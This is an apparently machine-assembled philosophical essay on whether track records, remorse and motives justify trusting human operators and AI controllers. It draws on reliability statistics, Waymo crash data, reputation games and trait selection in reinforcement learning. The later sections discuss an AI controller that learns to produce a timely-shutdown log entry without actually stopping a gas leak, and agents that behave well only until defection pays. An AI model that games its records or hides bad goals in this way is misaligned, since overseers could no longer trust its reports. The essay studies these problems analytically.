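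Véliz answers that it makes no sense to call something a moral agent unless we can evaluate it as responsible. This is partly a dispute about words. Everyone agrees that the dog saves lives, and that its handler has to answer for how it behaves. Véliz worries that if we call algorithms moral agents, we'll blame them and let off the people who made them. Floridi and Sanders's distinction needn't have this result, as long as people remember that being a moral agent in their sense doesn't make a machine responsible.

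Mark Coeckelbergh suggested in *Moral Appearances* (2010) that robots might need only the appearance of emotion. He accepted that robots that merely followed rules would be like psychopaths and could be dangerous. But he argued that we can't look into other people's minds either, and that human morality already relies on how people's emotions appear to us. A robot that learned to produce the right appearances could therefore take part in much of our moral life. Among people, though, these appearances are useful because they usually go with a change in behavior. A colleague who looks stricken after a near miss will usually be more careful for a while. We don't know whether the same is true of a robot, especially if its designers gave it the stricken look to reassure us.

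Suppose C had a twin, D, that would act exactly as C would in every possible emergency, and from the same motive in the functional sense, but only D felt anything. D would be no less likely than C to let the gas escape, so the people living downwind would be equally safe with either. D's feelings might still matter in other ways, because blame could hurt D and the residents would have someone to forgive. They might also prefer D for the same reason that John, in Kelsall's example, wanted a real friend and not just someone who kept his secret.

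Véliz might say the twins are impossible, because a machine without feelings couldn't behave like one with feelings in every case. If she is right, feeling matters to the owners because it affects conduct. Nobody can check that two agents would act alike in every possible emergency, so the owners have to ask whether remorse is a useful sign of how an agent will behave.

### Remorse and reoffending

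The best evidence comes from people who have broken the law. June Tangney and colleagues (2014), in *Two Faces of Shame*, measured how prone 476 jail inmates were to guilt and shame, and interviewed 332 of them about a year after their release. The more guilt-prone inmates were less likely to have reoffended. Inmates prone to shame tended to blame other people for their troubles, which was associated with more reoffending, but shame without such blaming was associated with less.

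This supports the distinction between remorse and shame and suggests that a tendency to feel guilty is a good sign. But the relationship was modest, and the study couldn't show that guilt was the cause, since guilt-prone people may differ in other ways. The study also used questions about imagined situations to measure a general tendency to feel guilty, and didn't measure how the inmates felt about their own crimes.

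Research on psychopathy examines people who show little remorse. Leistico and colleagues (2008) combined 95 studies that used standard psychopathy checklists. People with higher scores behaved worse, with an effect size of about 0.55 standard deviations, which researchers usually consider medium. But the checklists combine one group of traits that includes lack of remorse, callousness and superficial charm with another that includes impulsiveness, irresponsibility and a history of bad behaviour.

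Kennealy and colleagues (2010) separated the two groups of traits in an analysis covering 10,555 people. The impulsive and antisocial traits predicted violence with an effect size of 0.40 after allowing for the other group, while the group that includes lack of remorse added only 0.11. If you picked one violent and one non-violent person at random, the violent one would have the higher score roughly 53% of the time with an effect of 0.11 and roughly 61% of the time with an effect of 0.40, compared with 50% by chance. In a large review of research on sexual offenders, Hanson and Morton-Bourgon (2005) found that denying the crime and showing little empathy for the victim had little or no relation to reoffending.

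Remorse therefore seems to predict conduct only weakly, and considerably less well than impulsiveness and past behaviour do. These studies concern crime, and their findings may not hold for careful work in a control room. They also provide very little evidence about machines. A person without remorse may be dangerous partly because he also enjoys power or gets bored easily, and there is no reason to assume that a machine controller without feelings shares these traits.

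### What an apology is worth

People often look for remorse in an apology. In *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, Peter Kim and colleagues (2004) showed participants a video of a job interview with an accountant. The interviewer raised an accusation that she had filed an incorrect tax return in her previous job. In some versions the accusation was that she had misunderstood the tax rules, and in others that she had deliberately broken them to please a client. She either apologised or denied responsibility. An apology restored trust better than a denial when the accusation was about her competence, but a denial worked better when it was about her integrity.

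A likely explanation is that people know even able accountants sometimes make mistakes, but take a single dishonest act to reveal a person's character, so an apology for dishonesty confirms that the person is dishonest. When evidence of guilt came out later, however, those who had apologised were trusted more than those who had denied it.

The experiment measured what restores trust, which can differ from what makes someone trustworthy. A dishonest accountant who lies convincingly about what she did may win back more trust than one who confesses. If Operator A has falsified the alarm log, an apology may make the owners trust A less, although a confession is probably a better sign of trustworthiness than another lie.

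An apology from a language model is even weaker evidence. The philosopher Jonathan Birch describes a "gaming problem" in *The Edge of Sentience* (2024). Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, including descriptions of feelings, so they can produce the signs by which we recognise feelings whether or not they have any. They have also learned how people apologise. Suppose a model would apologise 98% of the time if it was going to avoid the error in future, and 95% of the time if it wasn't. If the owners first thought the two equally likely, the apology should raise their confidence that it would avoid the error only from 50% to about 51%. They would learn far more by giving it the same task again.

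In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Clara Colombatto, Birch and Stephen Fleming (2025) tested whether people trust a chatbot more if they think it has feelings. They asked 410 people how capable a language model was of consciousness and other mental states. The participants then made a series of decisions, which they could revise after seeing the model's advice. People who thought the model more conscious were no more likely to take its advice. Those who credited it with a greater capacity for experience, including emotions, took its advice slightly less, while those who thought it more intelligent took it more.

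The researchers didn't try to change anyone's beliefs about the model, so the results don't show what would happen if a company gave its chatbot a more emotional manner. Taking advice is also one form of reliance, and people might look for different qualities in a chatbot they want to confide in.

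## What a track record establishes

Operator A has twenty faultless years, and Controller C has the best test results. On one view, being trustworthy just means having a good enough record. Taddeo's *Modelling trust in artificial agents* (2010) gives the purest version of this view, for computer programs that delegate work to one another. Before a program delegates a task, it calculates another program's success rate at that kind of task. If the rate is above a threshold, the other program counts as trustworthy. The threshold depends partly on how well the first program could do the task itself, since it has no reason to delegate to a riskier program.

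A score applies only to one kind of task. A program that is very good at collecting data about shoppers may be bad at keeping the data private. A program with no record can still be given work, but other programs don't trust it yet. Taddeo compares the newcomer and the others with Crusoe and Friday when they first met. Programs can come to trust one they haven't dealt with by using its record with others, as buyers use other people's ratings of a website.

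The philosopher Alberto Giubilini objects that this isn't what people do when they trust someone. A climber can calculate whether a rope will hold him, and perhaps whether his friend is strong enough to pull him up, but he can't calculate whether she will make the effort. Giubilini would call the programs' attitude reliance. That may be the right word, but a record can also be evidence of effort. If the friend has pulled up her partner on each of 300 climbs, that record would help a climber judge whether she will try to pull him up too.

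More seriously, the ratio ignores the length of the record. A program that has succeeded in its only attempt has the same perfect score as one that has succeeded 1,000 times out of 1,000.

### The rule of three

Statisticians have a simple way to take length into account. Let p be the chance that an agent fails in any one trial. If p is the same every time, and the trials don't affect each other, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. We can then ask how large p would have to be for such a clean run to have only a 5% chance of happening:

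(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. So np is about 3, and

p ≈ 3/n

The rule of three gives an upper limit on the failure rate, with 95% confidence, but the true rate may be far lower.

If Controller C has come through 1,000 simulated emergencies without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3 in 1,000. Coleman's rule required the owners to find a candidate who succeeds more than 999 times in 1,000. To show that a candidate meets that standard, they would need about 3,000 runs without a failure.

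Operator A's record is harder to interpret, because its length, twenty years, doesn't show how many times A was tested. Most nights were quiet and would have passed safely even if A had been asleep. Those nights are still evidence about false alarms. If A has worked 4,000 shifts without a needless shutdown, the rate of needless shutdowns is probably below 1 in 1,300 shifts. But suppose there have been only four real emergencies, and A handled them all correctly. The rule of three is too rough for so few trials, so we need the equation, which gives an upper limit of 0.53 on A's failure rate, because an operator who fails in 53% of emergencies still has a 5% chance of handling four in a row.

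### One failure in a billion hours

The rule also applies to hours. Aviation authorities want any fault that would bring down an airliner to occur less than about once in a billion hours of flight. To show this by testing alone, engineers would need about three billion hours without such a fault, which would take a thousand aircraft flying day and night more than 340 years.

Two articles from 1993 explain why this is hard to get around. Ricky Butler and George Finelli, of NASA, considered having several teams write the same program separately and letting the majority of the versions decide. If two versions each fail independently in one hour out of 100,000, they will both fail in only one hour out of ten billion. But separate teams tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. To show that the versions are independent enough, engineers would need about as much testing as before.

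Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini asked how much confidence a run without failures justifies. If you start with no idea of the failure rate and then see t hours without a failure, the chance of another s hours without one is t/(t + s), on one standard way of representing that initial ignorance. After twenty years without a failure, the chance of one more such year is therefore about 95%, but the chance of another twenty is only 50%. Anyone much more confident than this needs other evidence, such as the simplicity of the design. Littlewood and Strigini argued that no practical period of testing would show such high reliability, not that no system could have it.

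### Driverless cars

Road deaths are also rare per mile driven. In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research institute RAND calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they were no deadlier than human drivers. Americans were dying on the road at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. Dividing three by this rate gives 275 million miles, which the cars would have to drive without a single death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

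Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has almost covered that distance, with 271.3 million miles up to June 2026. But most of the evidence about its cars concerns less serious crashes, because there are more of them.

The newest peer-reviewed comparison is Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues' *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (2025), which is Waymo's own research and covers 56.7 million miles. Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes than human drivers that caused any injury, set off an airbag or caused a serious injury. The largest reduction was in collisions with other vehicles at intersections. Those causing an injury were 96% less frequent (95% confidence interval 87–99%), and those setting off an airbag were 91% less frequent (76–98%).

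The human figure for injuries is partly an estimate. About a third of injury crashes never reach the police, and the researchers adjusted for this with a national figure that may be wrong for a particular city. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, dealt with the problem differently in an independent study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. They read 736 reports of crashes involving automated cars and asked whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each one. For 78% of them, the answer was no. They then compared Waymo's remaining driverless crashes, up to the end of 2024, with police records from the same areas:

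| Type of crash | Waymo, about 50 million miles | Human drivers, about 222 billion miles | Waymo's rate divided by the human rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reportable crashes | 64 (1.28 per million miles) | 4.06 per million miles | 0.32 (0.25–0.40) |
| Non-fatal injury | 14 (0.28 per million) | 1.49 per million | 0.19 (0.11–0.32) |
| Involving a cyclist | 3 (0.06 per million) | 0.05 per million | 1.19 (0.38–3.69) |
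| Fatal | 0 | 0.02 per million | no interval given |

The first two results are strong, and they agree with the company's own findings. The third establishes little because it rests on only three crashes, and the true rate could be anywhere from less than half the human rate to more than three times it. Waymo has since driven much further, and by June 2026 it had counted 9 crashes that injured a cyclist, compared with the 65 it would have expected from human drivers.

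The study has limits. About half of the Waymo cars in these crashes were empty, so there were fewer people to hurt. The comparison left out freeways. The human drivers included drunk and distracted ones, so the cars could beat the average without matching a sober, attentive driver. The results also apply only to Waymo. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) points out that other companies don't publish enough mileage data to show how often their cars crash.

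The study can show very little about deaths. In the areas it covered, human drivers were involved in a fatal crash about once every 45 million miles. Cars exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have had a one in three chance of covering 50 million miles without a fatal crash. By the rule of three, Waymo's true fatal crash rate could have been nearly three times the human rate.

If people have one fatal crash per 45 million miles, about 136 million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars were no worse. This is half of Kalra and Paddock's figure, partly because a fatal collision between two cars counts once for each driver. Waymo has driven twice the 136 million miles, but there has been at least one death. In September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo and fell into the road, where another car hit the motorcyclist and drove off, according to *Data*, a report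 on an Arizona news site. The 3 in the rule rises to about 4.7 with one failure and 6.3 with two, so the distance needed is about 215 million miles with one fatal crash and 285 million with two. Waymo's total lies between them, so a single crash could change the conclusion. Waymo doesn't report deaths separately, because it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant result.

The company reports 95% fewer crashes that killed or seriously injured someone than it would expect from human drivers, a difference of about 55 crashes. This is encouraging evidence about deaths, since many of the things that cause serious injuries also kill people. But it isn't proof, because the few serious crashes a machine has might be unusually deadly.

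A crash record can also include crashes the driver didn't cause. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 driverless Waymo crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind.

### Four assumptions

All these calculations rest on four assumptions, any of which can be false: that the agent hasn't changed, that conditions are the same, that the trials are independent and that someone has counted honestly.

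A software update can change the agent that earned the track record. In August 2025 Waymo released software that predicted other road users' behaviour in a new way. Some of its cars then stopped for school buses but drove on while the bus still had its stop arm out, because the software wrongly classed the car as being in the bus's way. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the feature for clearing the way was older, but the fault appeared only with the new release. The miles driven by earlier versions were therefore no evidence that the new one lacked the fault. Waymo had corrected the software in all 3,067 affected cars by 17 November, and the fault had caused no collisions. But the NTSB, which investigates US transport accidents, is examining further incidents involving school buses in Austin in January 2026.

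Waymo combines the miles of all its software versions, because if it started counting again after every update, it might never have a long record. The combined record therefore belongs to a series of related drivers, not to the one on the road today. People change too, though more slowly. The emergencies that A handled at thirty are weaker evidence about A at fifty, whose hearing may be worse.

Conditions change when an agent moves somewhere new. In April 2026, several Waymos in Phoenix drove past signs closing freeway ramps and into construction zones, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). A record from ordinary streets could not have revealed this problem. But records do sometimes carry over. In Atlanta, Waymo reported a statistically significant 86% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over more than 5.4 million miles. A typical driver would have had only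 about 1.2 serious or fatal crashes in that distance, so the Atlanta record was still too short to show much about those.

*In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) discusses a more expensive example, the first Ariane 5 rocket, launched in 1996. Its navigation software had worked properly on the Ariane 4. But the new rocket flew differently, and the number for its horizontal speed became too large for the space the program allowed. The rocket broke up about 37 seconds after launch.

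Trials aren't independent if the same cause can make many of them fail together. On 18 May 2026, seven Waymos in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes where construction was going on. Seven human drivers might each have made a different mistake, or none, but cars with the same software are more like one driver in seven places. If C's 1,000 simulated emergencies differ only in the weather outside, they may provide little more evidence than one would.

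An honest track record takes more than accurate figures, because the rules for what to count can leave out relevant crashes. In October 2025, a Waymo stopped in a lane of a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge. An SUV trying to get around it hit a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Waymo's comparison with human drivers excludes freeways, as well as crashes in which nothing touches the Waymo. The second rule is fair, because police figures for human drivers also leave out vehicles that weren't touched. But under this rule, a driver who often caused crashes but whose own car was never touched would have a perfect record.

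The owners can also mislead themselves by the way they choose. Suppose 100 operators are all so bad that each has only a 5% chance of a faultless career. About five will have one anyway. If the owners look only at operators with faultless records, they may hire one of the five. They would do better to ask how many people started out with A and what happened to the rest. (An agent might also have a hidden reason to behave well for as long as someone is counting, which is a separate problem.)

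### Reliability without seeing inside

Few systems have a record of 271 million miles, and many are so complicated that nobody can follow how they reach a result. In 2018, Juan Durán and Nico Formanek proposed a way to judge such systems, which they called computational reliabilism. Reliabilists hold that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, so you can be justified in believing what you see without knowing how your eyes work. Durán and Formanek applied the idea to computer simulations, and Durán's *Beyond transparency* (2025) extends it to machine learning. On this account, you are justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if a reliable algorithm produced it, and an algorithm is reliable if it gives true outputs most of the time.

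Reliability in this sense is more than a track record. Durán prefers to think of it as a propensity, meaning that the algorithm *would* usually be right over a suitable range of cases if they came up. Since nobody can observe a propensity directly, he looks for three kinds of indicator:

- **Technical performance**, such as test results and formal checks of the program.
- **Scientific practice**, such as whether the program applies established theory and whether experts have assessed it.
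- **Social scrutiny**, for which *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) gives the examples of stress-testing and debate among experts and the public.

Durán compares this with the way scientists came to rely on microscopes. They knew the laws of optics and something about what they were looking at, and other scientists could accept or reject their reports. The owners could ask similar questions about C, such as whether its design fits what chemists know about runaway reactions and whether outside engineers have tried to make it fail. Scrutiny by other people is weak evidence by itself, since the people who reused the Ariane 4 software presumably thought it was sound.

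Durán's example of a record that isn't enough is a program that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to identify criminals by their faces. It distinguished photographs of convicted or wanted people from photographs of others with about 95% accuracy. Durán argues that Wu and Zhang still had no justification for believing that anyone was a criminal because of their facial features, since no sound science connects the two. Carl Bergstrom and Jevin West suspected that the program had only learned to detect smiles, because the criminals' pictures were official identity photographs and the others came from the internet. If so, the program was accurate on those pictures but would have lost that accuracy on two sets of passport photos.

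The philosopher Paul Humphreys objected that reliabilists care too much about how often a system is right. Suppose a face-recognition program has an almost perfect record, but one day places an innocent person at the scene of a murder. The error hardly changes the program's success rate, but Humphreys thinks one this serious can be enough to stop us regarding the program as reliable. Durán replies that such errors happen when one of the indicators is inadequate, incorrect or missing. In the case of Ariane 5, for example, nobody had formally checked the software for the new rocket. Durán also sets out conditions under which people should suspend, revise or override their judgement that an algorithm is reliable.

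In a track record, the cause of an error matters more than how bad it was. One well-known program learned to tell huskies from wolves based partly on whether there was snow in the background. If it calls a husky in the snow a wolf, nobody is hurt, but the mistake may show that the program can't be relied on for any husky in the snow. A far worse mistake might come from a fault that will never happen again.

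A harder objection is about which cases to count. Buijsman, in *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?*, considers an AI system that is reliable over a large local range of inputs but unreliable over all possible inputs. The range determines whether its user is justified in believing the system, and Buijsman argues that we should use a restricted one. But then whoever chooses the range can decide whether the user is justified. Suppose that C handled 9,990 out of 10,000 simulated emergencies correctly, and that all ten failures were among the 20 emergencies that involved a power cut. C is then 99.9% reliable in emergencies and 50% reliable in emergencies with a power cut. If the power fails on a Sunday, the owners should use the second figure, but they don't need a separate one for Sundays.

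They can tell the difference because they know that a power cut affects the instruments and that the day of the week doesn't. Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, present computational reliabilism as an alternative to transparency, the approach of justifying a system's outputs by showing how it works inside. Computational reliabilism is useful when nobody can see inside, but people still need some idea of what a system responds to before they can decide which part of its record applies. The same is true of Operator A. If the owners cut the bonus next year, they will have to decide whether twenty years with the bonus are evidence about a year without it, which depends on why A has done the job so well.

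## Why good conduct can leave the motive open

The owners can't learn from twenty good years alone why A did the job so well, because different motives can produce the same conduct. Suppose they need another operator and choose at random from a pool in which 90% of the candidates are sincere and would never betray them. The other 10% are opportunists, who behave well until they have a great deal to gain by betrayal. The chosen candidate completes 1,000 ordinary tasks without a fault. How likely is it that the owners have picked an opportunist?

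Bayes' rule gives the answer:

odds after the record = odds before it × (chance of the record if sincere ÷ chance of the record if an opportunist)

Before the tasks, the odds were nine to one that the candidate was sincere. Sincere and insincere candidates were both certain to produce a faultless record, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds are still nine to one. The chance of betrayal at the first great temptation is therefore 10%, even though the rule of three put the failure rate below 0.3%.

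The rule was right about ordinary tasks, but it assumes that conditions stay the same, and the temptation changed them. A million more ordinary tasks wouldn't help. The 10% chance of betrayal depends entirely on the share of opportunists among the candidates, which employers seldom know. If half had been opportunists, the same record would have left a 50% chance of betrayal.

A record does help if bad motives sometimes show in ordinary work. If each opportunist had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being careless on any task, only about 37% of them would get through 1,000 tasks without a fault, and the chance that the owners had picked one would fall from 10% to about 4%. But sincere people make honest mistakes, and an opportunist with something to hide may take more care. If sincere candidates had the 1 in 1,000 error rate and opportunists made no errors, a faultless record would raise the chance of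 an opportunist from 10% to about 23%.

### How an enemy builds up credit

The example assumes that opportunists wait, and economists have explained why they would. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, studied games with a fixed number of rounds, in which formal theory had implied that nobody would bother to build a reputation. When they added a little uncertainty about what the players wanted, reputations became worth building. Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, applied this kind of reasoning to trust. In his model, one person has to decide whether to trust another whose motives are uncertain, and can learn about the other's reliability only from what he does.

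Imagine a general who receives reports from an informer. The informer may be a friend, who wants what she wants, or an enemy, who wants her to lose. She finds out after each report whether it was true. The reasoning then goes like this:

1. The general relies on the reports only as far as she thinks the informer is a friend. An enemy who lies in his first report does little damage, because she hardly acts on it.
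2. The lie also exposes him, and he loses every later chance to deceive her.
3. A true report helps the side he wants to defeat, which is a cost to him. But it makes her rely on him more, so a later lie will do more harm.
4. He therefore tells the truth as long as his credibility is worth more to him than the lie he could tell today. When a big enough opportunity comes, he spends it.

Suppose the enemy expects a chance next year to do 100 units of damage, but thinks it only 50% likely that he will still be in place. Waiting is then worth about 40 units to him, which is the 50 he can expect to do minus perhaps 10 for the help he has to give in the meantime. He won't lie today to do 5 units of damage, but he will lie to do 60. He will also lie to do 5 if he learns that the general is about to dismiss him, because his credibility is then worth nothing. Trifonov kept the officer's money in the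 same situation, when his credibility with the officer was about to lose its value.

Sobel's theory is encouraging in that it explains how partnerships can last without a binding contract. Even an enemy is useful while he tells the truth to build up his credibility. But the general learns about her informant's motives from a true report only if an enemy might have lied in his place, so she learns nothing about them when the matter is too small for an enemy to bother lying about.

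The common advice is to start with small stakes, which limit early losses, and raise them gradually, which exposes impatient opportunists. Suppose that ten of 100 candidates are opportunists, and that four of those ten would betray the owners for a middling prize. A test with such a prize would expose those four and leave 96 candidates, including six opportunists. The chance of betrayal at the greatest temptation would fall from 10% to about 6%. However, the remaining six are the most patient of the opportunists, and if they know that each success brings more responsibility, they have more reason to wait. Unless the owners are willing to offer the greatest temptation as a test, they will have to take the last step without having seen how a candidate responds to a temptation that large.

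The stakes that matter here are the agent's own. If a gas leak could kill hundreds of people but the operator has nothing to gain by ignoring it, an opportunist would shut the plant down as promptly as anyone. The danger is greatest when the operator has a lot to gain from a choice that would be disastrous for the town, for example when a shutdown would reveal that the operator had been skipping safety checks for months.

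### The envelope game

People seem to look for signs of this danger in advance. A colleague who agrees at once to proofread your paper makes a better impression than one who first asks how long it is, even if both end up reading it. *Cooperate without looking* (Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak, 2015) uses a game to explain why.

Two players play a game in rounds. At the start of each round, player 1 receives a sealed envelope containing a note of how much she would gain by defecting, which lets player 2 down. This temptation is low with probability p, which is more than one half, and otherwise high. She chooses whether to look inside, and then whether to cooperate or defect. Player 2 sees both choices and either stays or ends the game. If he stays, there is another round with probability w.

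When player 1 cooperates, she gets a and player 2 gets b, both positive. When she defects, she gets c_l if the temptation is low and c_h if it is high. Both are more than a, and player 2 gets a negative amount, d. The harm is large enough that

pb + (1 − p)d < 0

which means that player 2 would rather have no partner than one who cooperates only when the temptation is low.

Some invented numbers make the game easier to follow. Let player 1 earn 1 point for cooperating, 2 for defecting in four rounds out of five, and 30 for defecting in the fifth. Let w be 0.9, so that a partnership in which she always cooperates is worth a/(1 − w), or 10 points, to her. Suppose first that player 2 doesn't mind her looking and leaves only if she defects. She will open every envelope, cooperate while the temptation is 2, and defect as soon as she finds a 30, because 30 points now are better than 10 spread over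 the future. For looking and always cooperating to be an equilibrium, in which neither player could do better by changing strategy alone, the partnership has to be worth at least the *largest* temptation:

a/(1 − w) ≥ c_h

Now suppose that player 2 leaves if she so much as looks. She can no longer wait for a good moment to defect and keep the partnership until then. If she defects without looking, she gets 2 or 30 by chance, which averages 7.6 points. That is less than 10, so she does better to leave the envelopes shut and cooperate. Here the partnership only has to be worth the *average* temptation:

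a/(1 − w) ≥ p·c_l + (1 − p)·c_h

With these numbers, the second condition holds and the first doesn't, so cooperation can last only if player 1 doesn't look. The looking itself doesn't harm player 2. But if he gets 1 point from cooperation and loses 10 from a defection, he loses an average of 1.2 points a round with a partner who looks and defects when the temptation is high. Until the first high temptation, her record of cooperation is as good as that of someone who never looks, so his only warning is that she looks.

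When Hoffman and colleagues simulated populations in which more successful strategies spread, cooperation without looking often emerged without anyone having to reason it out, though some populations settled into permanent defection instead. The researchers suggest that love and principle work in a similar way, by keeping people from calculating what they will lose by being loyal. Harvard Gazette's *Playing the ‘envelope game’* (2015) contrasts Mother Teresa with the actor Sean Penn, who helped after Hurricane Katrina but was mocked for bringing a publicist and a photographer. *Cooperate without Looking in a Non-Repeated Game* (Hilbe, Hoffman and Nowak, 2015) makes the same point with a game that isn't repeated, in which people who don't look show that a large temptation won't sway them.

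Looking doesn't always matter. If the high temptation were 8 points instead of 30, player 1 would cooperate even after opening the envelope. Player 2 could also put up with a partner who looks if her defections did him little harm. The game also matters less if people can look in secret. Hoffman and colleagues assume that player 1 can't, and argue that people often give themselves away by hesitating, blushing or asking questions. A practised swindler may do none of these things, and a machine can't blush.

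The plant's owners want an operator who thinks hard about the pressure readings and the wind direction, but not about the bonus. Similarly, Hoffman and colleagues say that we want politicians to weigh the deaths a war would cause but not its effect on their own re-election. Operator A presumably does think about the bonus. Rather than replace A, the owners could pay the same bonus whether or not the plant shuts down, so that A would have very little to gain by keeping it running.

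### Circumstances that never arise

Philip Pettit thinks that good conduct in untested circumstances matters even if those circumstances never come about. He argued for this in *The Robust Demands of the Good* (2015), and Pettit (2018), in *Restating the claims*, clarified the argument for his critics. It has roughly four steps:

1. Love, honesty and respect each provide a "thin" benefit. Love provides care, honesty provides truth-telling, and respect provides restraint.
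2. Someone can provide the thin benefit without the richer good. A man who tells you the truth today only because it suits him hasn't given you his honesty.
3. To give you the richer good, he must also be disposed to provide the benefit in other possible circumstances, including very unlikely ones, as long as the reasons for it still apply, nothing more important overrides them and he is able to act on them.
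4. So whether you have his honesty today depends partly on what he would do in situations that may never arise.

Pettit's example of an unlikely situation comes from Oscar Wilde's *The Importance of Being Earnest*. If you love Jack, you would still care for him if he had a name you disliked. A name may be extremely unlikely ever to come between you, but your love ought to cover that case as fully as a likely one. Pettit calls this "probabilistic insensitivity" and explains it by saying that we want different things from nature and from other people. Against a virus, we want the best odds we can get, so we welcome a vaccine. When a benefit depends on someone else's free choice, we also want it to be secure against that person's whims, so we welcome the law's protection even among people who wish us well. Someone who acts out of love or honesty doesn't reconsider each time the incentives change,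 and so would leave the envelope shut in the envelope game.

The argument explains why John, whose false friend Charlie kept his secret because John was rich, has lost something even if he stays rich for life. It is less convincing as advice to the owners. If they treated improbable emergencies as seriously as probable ones, they might spend as much on guarding against a meteorite as against a stuck valve. Pettit doesn't ask this of them, since he accepts that probability is what matters for dangers that don't depend on anyone's will. Controller C seems to be that kind of danger, like the virus, unless it has something like a will of its own. The townspeople might still reasonably object to their safety depending on A's bonus, however unlikely the owners are to change it.

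Pettit also concedes that such a disposition "may not be very stable". A person who would be honest in this conversation under any incentives may be less honest in ten years. So even if the owners could be sure that B cares about the town today, they would need some other reason to expect that concern to last.

### Predicting conduct and valuing the motive

One claim is that motives matter because they help predict what an agent will do in conditions nobody has observed. A second claim, easily confused with the first, is that a good motive matters in itself, even if it never changes what the agent does. The opportunist example, Sobel's theory and the envelope game support only the predictive claim. Pettit's argument is closer to the second, because he values a loving or honest disposition for the security inherent in it, whether or not anyone ever needs that security.

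If the owners knew exactly how A and B would act in every emergency the plant could have, the predictive claim would give them no further reason to ask about motives, though the other claim still might. Even without such knowledge, a motive adds little to the prediction when the conditions of the job closely match those of the record. It becomes important when the stakes rise, the supervision stops or the incentives change.

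A motive-neutral account of trustworthiness can accept all of this. On Simion and Willard-Kyle's account, for example, an opportunist's disposition to fulfil obligations is weak in any set of conditions that includes great temptations, so they can call the opportunist untrustworthy without requiring a good motive. The owners need not require one either, but they do need some reason to expect good conduct to continue in situations the record doesn't cover, and a motive is one possible reason.

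But good motives can fail too. John Darley and Daniel Batson (1973) sent 40 seminary students to give a short talk in another building, some of them on the parable of the Good Samaritan. On the way, each passed a man slumped in a doorway, coughing and groaning. Of those who had plenty of time, 63% offered help, compared with 10% of those who had been told they were late. The sample was small, but the hurried students probably didn't care so much less about other people. Experiments on giving money have had mixed results. Hoffman and colleagues cite research in which people who decided quickly were more cooperative, whereas *Rethinking spontaneous giving* found that extreme time pressure and mental exhaustion favoured selfish choices.

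Suppose that 90% of candidates are sincere and 10% are opportunists. In a real emergency shutdown, with its time pressure, 20% of the sincere candidates would freeze or panic, and every opportunist would be tempted into betraying the owners. The total chance of failure is then 28%, with 18 percentage points from sincere candidates and 10 from opportunists. Regular drills might save more lives than any investigation of motives. They would also test the sincere candidates fairly, because panic can show up in a realistic drill, but an opportunist who recognises a drill has every reason to perform well.

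The objection shows that a good motive isn't enough, and may not even be the most important thing to look for. But it doesn't restore the value of the opportunist's record. Panic and opportunism also call for different precautions. A second operator gives some protection against one who panics, since both may not panic at once, but less against a patient opportunist, who can wait until the second operator is away.

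### What reward leaves open

A system can have a misleading record without planning to deceive anyone. Many AI systems learn by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites the example of a game-playing agent that earned a reward for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right rather than to look for the coin. As long as nobody moved the coin, either goal led to the same conduct and the same reward.

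Controller C could have a similar fault. If its designers rewarded it whenever the simulator recorded a timely shutdown, C may have learned either to stop the gas or to produce the right entry in the record. Its 1,000 successful runs are consistent with both. The difference would appear only if the record didn't match what happened to the gas, for example because a valve had stuck open while the log showed it as closed. Here "sincere" and "opportunist" are only labels for goals, and C could be an "opportunist" without waiting for a chance to misbehave.

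In December 2026, Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research offered a mathematical framework for studying which goals and habits training encourages. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents it as Trait Selection Decomposition. The framework measures the pressures in training that make a trait, such as politeness, cheating or aiming at reward for its own sake, more or less common in a model's behaviour. The researchers also checked it against actual training runs. They want to replace arguments about what training might encourage with measurements, so that developers can change the part of the training responsible for a bad trait.

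A separate paper, *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026), does a related calculation with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. In its simplest form,

change in how common a trait is = covariance of the trait with reward ÷ average reward

The covariance is positive if attempts that show the trait tend to earn more than those that don't. Suppose C aims at the simulator's record in 20% of its attempts, and that these earn an average of 0.8 points while the others earn 0.5. The average reward is 0.56, and the covariance is 0.2 × 0.8 × (0.8 − 0.5), or 0.048. Dividing the covariance by the average reward gives about 0.086, so one round of selection raises the trait's share of attempts from 20% to nearly 29%. Real training is more complicated, but the equation shows why a trait can spread even if nobody meant to reward it. In the paper's toy example, the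 reward depended only on the quality of an action, yet an unrewarded trait became more common when it tended to accompany high-quality actions and rarer when it tended to accompany low-quality ones.

If two goals earn exactly the same reward, the covariance is zero, so this simple kind of selection favours neither. The result may then depend on where the system started. *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, by the research group Geodesic, describes a "rich-get-richer" effect, in which training amplifies whichever way of doing a task the model already used more.

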